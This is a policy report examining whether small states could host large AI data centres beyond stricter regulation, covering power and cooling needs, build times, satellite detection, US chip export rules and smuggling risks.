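Gas turbines may be harder to get than the gas. Three manufacturers, based in the United States, Germany and Japan, make most of the world's large turbines, so a haven would depend on companies from countries that might want to stop it. Three turbines the size of Singapore's backup units could barely supply a gigawatt, and a site without a grid connection would need at least one more to cover repairs. One mid-sized turbine and a spare could run the 40 MW site.

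Diesel generators usually provide the backup, and plans for one of Anthropic's data centres include 238 of them. In the United States, air-pollution law imposes heavy permitting requirements on sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI notes that gigawatt-scale generators could reach this limit within hours. A state could waive such rules and let a developer run on diesel until a better power source was ready, which would be expensive but would get the data centre running sooner.

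Sunny states could also use solar panels and batteries. In January 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, announced a plan to supply 1 GW around the clock from 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, at a cost of about $6 billion. Such a plant needs no fuel deliveries or turbines, but it takes up a large area of desert, which Singapore and Bhutan don't have.

### Cooling in hot and dry places

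Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Fans and air conditioning can cool an ordinary data centre, where each rack draws about 10 kW. An AI rack draws more than 100 kW, which produces too much heat for air to carry away efficiently, so developers pump liquid coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a separate supply of water, which carries it out of the computer rooms.

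The site then has to release the heat outdoors, commonly in one of two ways. A *water-cooled chiller* works like a refrigerator that moves the heat into a second loop of water. This loop runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. An *air-cooled chiller* blows outside air across its coils instead. It evaporates no water but generally uses more electricity, especially on hot days. Some coastal or riverside sites could also discharge the warm water into the sea or river, though this could harm wildlife there.

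A dry state can therefore save water by spending more on power. Suppose a hot climate raised the ratio of facility power to IT power from 1.3 to 1.5. A site with 1 GW of computing equipment would need another 200 MW, or 1.75 TWh a year. At the Norwegian industrial price, this would cost about $74 million a year, very little compared with the $44 billion needed to build the site. The extra 200 MW would be a bigger problem where power is already short. In places like the Gulf, the extra demand would also peak in summer, when air conditioning raises everyone else's demand.

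American data centres directly used about 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, while agriculture used some 2,000 times as much. A large site with cooling towers could still strain the supply of a small island or a dry town, so critics in Trinidad have reason to ask about it. The government could require air-cooled chillers, which would cost the developer more. Cold states such as Norway and Iceland save money on cooling, but having the power is a much bigger advantage.

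### Land, fibre, builders and spare parts

Land rarely limits where AI data centres can be built. OpenAI's Abilene site covers 3.5 square kilometres, about 0.5% of Singapore's area. But land and power have become scarce and expensive in Singapore, and some of the demand for data centres has moved across the border to Malaysia.

A site also needs fibre-optic links to the outside world. Heather West, a Eurasia Group analyst cited by GZERO Media, says that training can happen almost anywhere, but data centres that answer users need to be close to them. Brookings makes the same distinction. This overstates the importance of distance for chatbots, since writing an answer takes far longer than sending it, but distance does matter for uses such as self-driving cars and video games.

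Capacity and reliability are more serious concerns, since an island that depends on one or two undersea cables could lose its customers if a ship's anchor cuts the cables. Trinidad lies where several cables meet, and Mauritius is investing in more cables. Poor connections and limited energy have held back Chinese investment in Central Asian data centres.

Around 3,000 people were working on the Abilene site in July 2025. Few small countries have that many spare electricians, pipefitters and engineers with the right experience, and even the United States is short of them. A host country could bring in foreign crews, as the Gulf states do for most large projects, if it can house them and the specialists are available.

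Once open, a site needs a steady supply of replacement parts. Brookings notes that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Many of these parts come from a few foreign suppliers, and a remote site would have to keep costly spares in stock. War makes the problem worse. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, cutting their power and triggering fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. Reinforced buildings and air defences can reduce the danger, but Brookings doubts that they would reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drone attacks. A developer choosing between the Gulf and Norway would have to weigh this risk against the Gulf's money and willingness to build.

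### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the limits of national grids by putting data centres on water or in orbit, but their projects so far are tiny. Nautilus Data Technologies opened a data centre of a few megawatts on a barge in Stockton, California, in 2021. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025, but the 10²⁶ run would need about 29,000. National laws still apply in both places. A ship on the high seas is under the law of the state whose flag it flies, so a developer could choose a permissive flag, as shipping companies do. But a barge that takes power from the shore is also under the law of the coastal state whose waters it is in. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives the state that registers a satellite jurisdiction over it, and requires states to authorise and supervise their own companies' space activities. A small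 state could register the satellite, but launching it on an American rocket would still require a licence from the US government, which reviews the payload.

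## How long does a large AI data centre take to build, and can it be seen?

Even a state with enough power would need roughly one to four years to build a gigawatt campus, mostly because electrical equipment and grid connections are slow to obtain. Satellites can observe much of the construction, so other governments would have time to respond. A site of a few tens of megawatts would give them much less evidence.

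### From bare land to a working site

A developer starts by securing land and applying for permits, which typically cover the building, its water supply and the air pollution from its backup generators. It also asks the utility for a grid connection. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the load, plans any upgrades, orders equipment and builds a substation to lower the voltage for the site.

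Meanwhile, contractors clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and add a roof and walls. They then install the cooling equipment, generators and wiring. The chips arrive near the end, when technicians install the racks, connect them and test everything under load. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, or longer if the cooling or power equipment isn't yet in place. Large campuses open one building at a time, so the first chips can be running while other buildings are still only foundations.

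Many of these steps overlap, and the slowest one sets the opening date.

| Step or item | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Grid connection, US average | 4 years |
| Grid connection of 100 MW, Northern Virginia | 7 years |
| Building shell, most US markets | 18–24 months |
| Large power transformers | 2–4 years |
| Power cables for the grid | 2–3 years |
| Large gas turbines | 3–5 years |
| High-end memory for AI chips | 1–2 years |
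| Fitting out a finished building | 5 months |

The connection and shell times come from *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). Lovely reports that the average wait for power was only 12–18 months in 2022. It has grown because data centres have become much larger and grid operators have more applications than they can handle. The cable figure comes from an International Energy Agency (IEA) survey reported in Industrial News' *Increasing infrastructure needs impacting transmission grid development*. The wait for memory and the five-year wait for turbines come from the IEA's 2026 report on AI, as cited in the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*.

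Transformers are scarce everywhere. In a mid-2025 survey reported by Power Magazine, large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the ones that connect power stations to the grid took an average of 144. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Smaller transformers, which serve local customers, have become easier to get.

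Turbine makers have also sold years of output in advance. The American manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its German rival Siemens Energy had nearly 70 GW on order and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

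In November 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest American campuses take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power, a range that includes forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expected to pass a gigawatt in February 2026. In July, the site's computing load was still just under a gigawatt, though its facility power, which includes cooling, would have been higher. Even if facility power reached a gigawatt only that month, the build took about seventeen months.

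Huawei's Horinger campus in China has grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building, with 42 MW of IT power, was running by June 2025, twenty months later. The campus took another fourteen months to reach 170 MW.

### How xAI went faster

xAI saved time on Colossus 2 by starting without a large grid connection or permanent turbines. The data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but it draws power from a gas plant about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, describe how the company began running temporary turbines there in late 2025. The turbines came mounted on trailers, and by August 2026 there were 69 of them, with a combined capacity of 1,771 MW.

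Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls in March 2026, but construction fell behind and the trailers stayed. In late July only 14 of the 69 trailers had pollution controls. Gauld and colleagues used a NASA satellite to measure the plant's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. From March to August these emissions averaged 870 kg an hour, about 19 times what they expected from the permitted turbines.

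A haven could easily copy the lenient treatment. A government that wanted the project could approve the turbines in days and move the developer to the front of the connection queue, which may be short anyway in a small country. Some authorities elsewhere have instead imposed moratoriums on new data centres while they work through the backlog, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025).

Getting the turbines would be harder. The IEA calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its load, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The turbines at Colossus 2 average 26 MW each, so a gigawatt site would need 50 to 66 of them. Companies have already proposed 70 GW of on-site power for data centres, almost all of it in the United States, and a small state would have to outbid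 them. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than a grid connection while turbines are this scarce.

The 40 MW site that could train a 10²⁶ model would need only two or three of these trailers. It could also use smaller transformers, or take over a closed factory's grid connection. A determined government could probably remove most of the delay for a project of that size.

### Estimating power and compute from above

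Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts measure data centres whose owners publish little. They find sites through company announcements, news reports and permits, and sometimes by searching satellite images of an area. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

Cooling gives the best measure of size, because the amount of heat it can remove shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. The analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans. They then use a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to estimate the capacity of each unit:

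IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The analysts then calculate facility power by multiplying the result by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for most others.

One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 MW, close to the 212 MW implied by the water flow in a permit document.

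To estimate compute, the analysts divide the IT power by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment use. They often don't know which chips a site uses, so they infer the type from what the owner had bought by the previous quarter. Computing power per megawatt depends heavily on the chip. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Abilene site has 824 MW of IT power and about 1,019,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), while Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW but only 818,000 H100e. Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, has 170 MW and 81,000 H100e, or about two-fifths as much computing power per megawatt as Abilene.

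**How accurate are the estimates?** Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same fans can run at different speeds. Its results fell between 77% and 118% of the values Epoch AI had from other evidence. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same values, so this comparison is a weak test of how accurate the model would be for a new site. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site that it puts at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW.

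Larger errors can come from mistaking one kind of equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model also doesn't work for some designs, including Amazon's standard buildings. Permits help catch such mistakes, but many local authorities don't put them online, and companies change their plans after filing. At Abilene, the analysts had six estimates of each building's power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

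Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. Some satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. Epoch AI used these traces, along with water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside, to work out when buildings at Horinger opened.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, and by early December 99 sites with 46%. The 46% estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%, because the world total is uncertain.

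The other half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI starts with the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The 99 sites average about 160 MW of IT power, four times as much as the 40 MW site. The database therefore shows that outsiders can measure most of the very large campuses they examine, but it is poor evidence of how many small sites they would miss.

### What an independent analyst could see

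The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what ordinary satellite photographs reveal about two sites of at least 50–100 MW: a data centre under construction in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus 1, which was already running. Its author was a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

Khazna, an Emirati data centre company, announced the 100 MW Ajman project in October 2024 and promised to have it running by the third quarter of 2025. The author compared its announcements with images taken between May 2024 and November 2025. An image from the day before the first announcement was consistent with it, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that workers hadn't finished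 the foundations. Some work could have been done in the eighteen days between, but the steelwork was still only nearing completion in August, so the announcement was premature unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures".

By then Khazna had moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026, 26 months after the announcement. 100 MW was taking over two years even in a rich country that is keen to build data centres.

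Some of the equipment visible in images of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre could be checked against public records. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, so it probably supplied about 150 MW too, and the utility's later announcements roughly confirmed this. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had permission for only 15. The company removed the extra turbines after residents complained.

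The author concluded that satellite photographs work well for following construction at a known site, but much less well for finding a site or monitoring its work once it is open. Even a very large data centre may look too much like other industrial buildings for an analyst to find it without a lead. Clouds can block the view, and recent high-resolution pictures are expensive. Similarly, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites could detect the construction of data centres but would be unlikely to distinguish AI sites from others.

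### How much warning would other states get?

A gigawatt campus in a small state would almost certainly attract attention, because it would cover several square kilometres, employ thousands of builders and use a noticeable share of the country's electricity. Going by Epoch AI's range, it would take between one and 3.6 years to get from the first land clearing to a gigawatt, and other governments would have that long to notice it.

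Observers might not understand what they were seeing early in construction, because the equipment that identifies an AI data centre goes in towards the end of each building's construction. In May 2024 the Ajman site was two fenced yards with some storage units, near a housing development. At Horinger, contractors cleared three areas at once, but only two later got the amount of cooling that AI chips need.

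A campus can also be used long before it is finished. One building at Abilene has about 147 MW of facility power, over three times what the 10²⁶ run needs. If a haven copied that design, other states might have a year or more before the campus reached a gigawatt, but only a few months after recognising the first building before its first large training run. They could still act during those months, because most of the chips would not have arrived.

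A 40 MW site is a harder case. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can detect most data centres above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100e, unless someone is deliberately hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The 10 MW figure comes from one open-source test, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. That kind of test doesn't measure how often the program would mistake other buildings for data centres, which would matter a lot in a search of a whole country.

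On this evidence, other states could probably identify a 40 MW site as a data centre, but would find it much harder to tell that it was training a frontier model. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it leaves out many corporate and Chinese ones. Most data centres above 10 MW do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites.

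A new data centre would be easier to notice in a small state, though. Northern Virginia added more than a gigawatt of data centres in 2025, enough for 25 sites of 40 MW, so one more would hardly be noticeable. In Bhutan, a 40 MW site would be among the country's largest electricity customers. If a developer rented space in a data centre that was already open, there would be no construction to see.

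### Signals other than satellite images

Orders for heavy equipment can give the earliest warning of a large site. A gigawatt of new turbines would appear in a manufacturer's order book three to five years before delivery, well before anyone cleared the land. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using documents from data centre suppliers in this way, since the buildings contain many specialised parts besides chips. This signal is weak for a site that needs only a few ordinary generators and transformers.

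**Power contracts** are moderately useful for spotting a data centre, which draws a large and fairly steady load day and night, while most offices and shops use much less after closing. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines draw power in a similar way, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that governments may share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. A haven might refuse to share it, but its neighbours could still notice if it asked to import more power, as Bhutan would have to in winter.

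**Staff movements** are weak evidence of where the chips are, because researchers can work from another country and a data centre needs few people once it is open. They are better evidence that a company is moving its research. Whistleblowers can reveal much more, whatever the size of the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore expects whistleblower programmes to remain useful even if developers split their work among small clusters. But no government can count on someone coming forward, and a small site has fewer people who could.

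**Chip sales records** are the strongest of these signals for small sites, since a few companies make almost all the chips and can record who buys them. Even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would still be enough for about 34 clusters of 29,000, so sales records work better for future purchases than for chips already in circulation.

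Chips are also often used by companies that don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing power. A sales record might lead investigators to a cloud company's data centre, but they would need the company's customer records to find out who was training a model there.

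## Whose permission does a country need to import AI chips?

A government that learned of a planned haven could try to stop the chips from arriving. The US government has the most power to do this, because American export law covers nearly every advanced AI chip, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan. As of December 2026, Norway, Iceland, Paraguay and many other states can import these chips without a US licence, but US officials could quickly start requiring one.

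### From design to data centre

An American company such as Nvidia, AMD or Google designs the processor, using design software mostly from American firms. It sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC.

TSMC builds the circuits on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. ASML's lithography machines print the finest patterns, and other machines add thin films, etch parts of them away and check the result. Many of these other machines come from three American companies: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

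The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory. A packaging plant, often TSMC's, joins the processor and the memory on one base. Other manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the finished chips into servers.

A haven that chose another brand would still depend on this supply chain, unless it bought from China, the only country with a largely separate supply. AMD's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are also American designs made by TSMC. A European or Japanese startup could design its own chip, but TSMC, Samsung or Intel would have to make it, and all three use American machines.

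Other governments in the supply chain also have some power. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's machines, and Taiwan has its own export controls. In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them two days later. A supplier may therefore use chips as leverage in disputes unrelated to smuggling or AI.

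### Why American law covers chips made in Taiwan

Export controls traditionally apply to goods that leave a country. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American controls to goods that have never been in the United States, if their makers used American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers it. For AI chips, the rule has two main conditions:

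1. The chip is powerful enough to be on the American control list.
2. The chip is a direct product of certain American technology or software, or it comes from a factory with essential equipment that is.

One essential machine can be enough to meet the second condition, and TSMC's factories contain many. TSMC obeys the rule because it would otherwise risk losing the machines, parts and servicing it needs. In 2020 the US government applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers.

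BIS has since extended this approach to other parts of the supply chain. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covered foreign-made chipmaking equipment, and BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China at the same time.

American law can cover a chip without requiring a licence for it. When TSMC makes an Nvidia chip for a buyer in Iceland, the chip is under American jurisdiction, but the exporter needs a licence only if the rules restrict that destination, buyer or use. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the AI chip version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule still applies to destinations worldwide. The US government could therefore block sales to Iceland just by adding it to a list of restricted destinations, without claiming any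 new jurisdiction.

### How the rules changed

BIS first restricted AI chips on October 7, 2022, mainly to limit China's access to them. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has also needed a licence for chips at its sites in other countries, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms.

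In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, with many exceptions. Eighteen allies, including Norway, would have kept nearly free access. Most other states, including Iceland and Paraguay, would each have had a basic allowance of about 50,000 H100s for 2025–2027, though approved data centre operators could have brought in more. The rule also controlled the weights of the most capable closed models.

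This rule came closer than any other American rule to a general limit on havens. Its basic allowance of 50,000 H100s would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but that is only about 3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Under that allowance, Iceland could have hosted a training run but not a leading developer.

Companies and foreign governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS applied it only to certain groups of countries and to companies from China and other states under an American arms embargo. In January 2026 the government loosened its policy towards China with a rule that let officials consider some direct exports of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them (Federal Register,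 2026).

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including its control on model weights. It introduced new restrictions on chips in the same document.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the public can still comment.

The first set of restrictions depends on where the chips are going. Exporters need a licence to ship to states in three BIS country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (states under an American arms embargo, including China). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning someone may pass the chips on to a forbidden buyer. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in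 Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for this.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five added countries as long as monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American developer could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters there.

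The second set of restrictions depends on who uses the chips. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could previously rent them in a third country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export controls.

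The new rule closes much of the gap by controlling the chips in the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from the arms-embargoed states or Macau. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by asking no questions. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

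**The threshold.** "A large amount" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that American export controls use for chips. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

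An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so its TPP is about 15,800 for both. It would take about 760 H100s to reach the threshold of 12,000,000, and they would draw roughly 1 MW before cooling. Chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 racks have a TPP of about 40,000 each, so 300 of them, or just over four racks, would reach the threshold.

Frontier pretraining needs far more than 760 H100s, which at 40% of peak speed would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. That many chips could still run many copies of a finished model or fine-tune one, so the threshold also covers a good deal of ordinary commercial use. The only exemption based on type of work is for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

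Operators can't avoid the threshold just by dividing chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts data centres that share work over a network as a single system. The firm suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule combines sites, and advises those with several sites to check whether theirs might count as linked.

For a haven, the limit depends on the customer's nationality. A data centre in Iceland would need no licence to rent 100,000 H100s to a French developer that wanted to avoid European rules, but it would need one to rent 1,000 to a Chinese developer.

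### Which would-be hosts need a licence?

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* assigns countries to groups. Together, these groups and the November rule show where several possible hosts stood in early December 2026.

| State | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland, Norway, Portugal | No | Close partners in group A:5 |
| Bhutan, Paraguay, Trinidad and Tobago | No | Outside D:1, D:4 and D:5 |
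| Malaysia, Singapore | Yes, except for US-headquartered companies | Added in November 2026 |
| Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia | Yes | Group D:4 |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for approved recipients | Separate rule of July 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Group D:1 |

The list doesn't match which countries could best host a large site. Norway and Paraguay have some spare electricity and can import chips freely, while the Gulf states have the largest funds but need permission. The UAE moved to the favoured group A:5 in July, but Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that this does little for a company that isn't on the approved list.

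Even without a licence requirement, a newcomer may struggle to get chips. Nvidia has large customers with long-standing orders, and high-bandwidth memory takes one to two years to obtain. Exporters also have to check that the buyer is not a front for a restricted company. An unknown firm in Bhutan that ordered 29,000 H100s, enough for the 10²⁶ run, would probably face many questions about who was paying and who its customers were.

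### Would the US government use these powers against a haven?

The current rules are aimed at China and other rivals. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A haven with lax safety laws would not violate the rule if it kept Chinese companies away.

US officials could still restrict such a haven without much difficulty. The Commerce Secretary can add a country to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule describes the listed countries in terms of diversion, which might be an awkward basis for restricting a haven that diverted nothing. But BIS could also write a new rule, without consulting the public first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports for national security or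 foreign policy reasons.

BIS could draw its justification from the November rule, which already cites the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. An unregulated developer in Paraguay could create the same dangers. The rule also lists possible penalties for states that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, a lower export control status, and placing companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods.

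The US government's willingness to act is less certain and depends partly on whose rules the developer was escaping. If Congress had passed strict AI laws, an offshore developer would undermine American policy and might also take business from American companies that obeyed them. If the developer was avoiding European law, the US government might not object, and might even invite the company to the United States.

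The treatment of the UAE suggests what officials care about. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) justifies the country's new status by citing its military cooperation, its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States, and its efforts to control sensitive exports. It does not cite the strictness of Emirati AI law as a reason. BIS also says it wants to promote American technology around the world, which is a reason to approve sales.

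There is little sign that the US government would currently deny chips to a friendly state over weak safety rules. An international agreement could change this if its members made access to chips conditional on following common rules, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes. The members would already have the legal powers to do this.

The mere possibility of new restrictions may discourage investors. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that within days of the November rule, investors and lenders were reassessing the risks, especially for projects that relied on Chinese demand.

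A lender to a haven would have similar worries. A gigawatt campus takes one to four years to build, and in less than two years the US government announced worldwide licensing, abandoned it, eased its rules for China and the UAE, and tightened them for Malaysia. Stan reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although BIS issued it. This suggests that chip policy now follows the government's wider economic and diplomatic aims, which makes it harder for a lender to predict.

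### Smuggling and enforcement

If the US government restricted chip exports to a haven, the haven could try to buy chips through intermediaries. Typically, a company in an unrestricted country orders the servers and lies about who will use them. It then resells them to the real buyer, sometimes through several other companies.

This appears to have worked for China on a large scale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That is as much power as 37 sites of 40 MW, each big enough for the 10²⁶ run. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own data, but even if it is several times too high, enough chips for serious training have reached China despite enforcement.

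The best-known suspected case of chips being diverted to China involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia and Megaspeed made chip deals worth $12 billion and that some of the hardware may have ended up in China. The Information puts the chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. These figures measure different things, and the investigation is ongoing. If the lower figure is right, the money would have paid for nearly four complete 40 MW sites.

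BIS is a small agency with officers in only a few foreign countries. They can't inspect every data centre that has bought American chips, so BIS relies heavily on companies to check their own customers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) extended these duties to foundries and packaging companies. A few months earlier, TSMC had stopped shipments to the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip it made for Sophgo turned out to match one in a Huawei AI processor.

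Foundries must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer grounds when the designer is from a country that needs a licence. A haven under restrictions would therefore also find it hard to get TSMC to make an AI chip it had designed itself.

Smuggling chips would probably be riskier for a small state than for China. China has thousands of technology companies and data centres where smuggled chips are hard to find, and it has less to lose because it is already under heavy restrictions. Paraguay or Bhutan would have to bring tens of thousands of chips to one large site that its neighbours could see, and it could lose access to many other American goods if officials traced them. Smugglers may also use a state that can still import chips freely as a stop on the way to China, which could put that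 state on the restricted list even if its government was not involved.

### Control after delivery

Chips remain under American jurisdiction after they arrive. The owner may need a licence to sell them to another company in the same country, or to use them for a restricted purpose. But if the host government refuses to cooperate, American officials have few ways to enforce these rules.

They could cut off **spare parts**. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly 250 of which involved the chips or their memory. If each of those chip and memory faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.5% of its chips in 54 days, or about 10% a year. Many such faults need only a restart, so the true loss would be lower. A site without replacement chips could finish a 100-day run and continue for several years, though it would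 also need spare networking and cooling equipment. Being unable to buy the next generation of chips would hurt the owner more.

Cutting off **software** would also work slowly. Nvidia's customers need its drivers and programming tools, but installed copies would keep working, though without updates, security fixes or technical support. In 2025 Nvidia publicly denied that its chips contained a "kill switch" that would let anyone disable them remotely.

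Some American lawmakers want exported chips to have **location verification**. In one design, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow the location. Nvidia has developed optional software that uses a similar method.

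This would help officials discover that chips sold to Malaysia had moved to China. It would help much less with a haven that had bought its chips legally, because the chips would be where the seller expected. Officials would need another way to learn what the owner was training on them.

### Could a haven use Chinese chips?

Chinese chips could support some frontier work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has almost three times the capacity needed for the 10²⁶ run, but only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. A haven with a copy of Horinger could train some very capable models, but it could run far fewer experiments than a leading developer.

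Using Huawei's chips would also take more electricity, since those at Horinger provide only about two-fifths as much computing power per megawatt as the newer Nvidia chips at Abilene. A cluster of 29,000 H100e would draw around 60 MW with Huawei's chips and 23 MW with Nvidia's. Norway or Paraguay could supply the extra power for one cluster without much trouble, but for a site the size of Abilene the difference would be more than a gigawatt.

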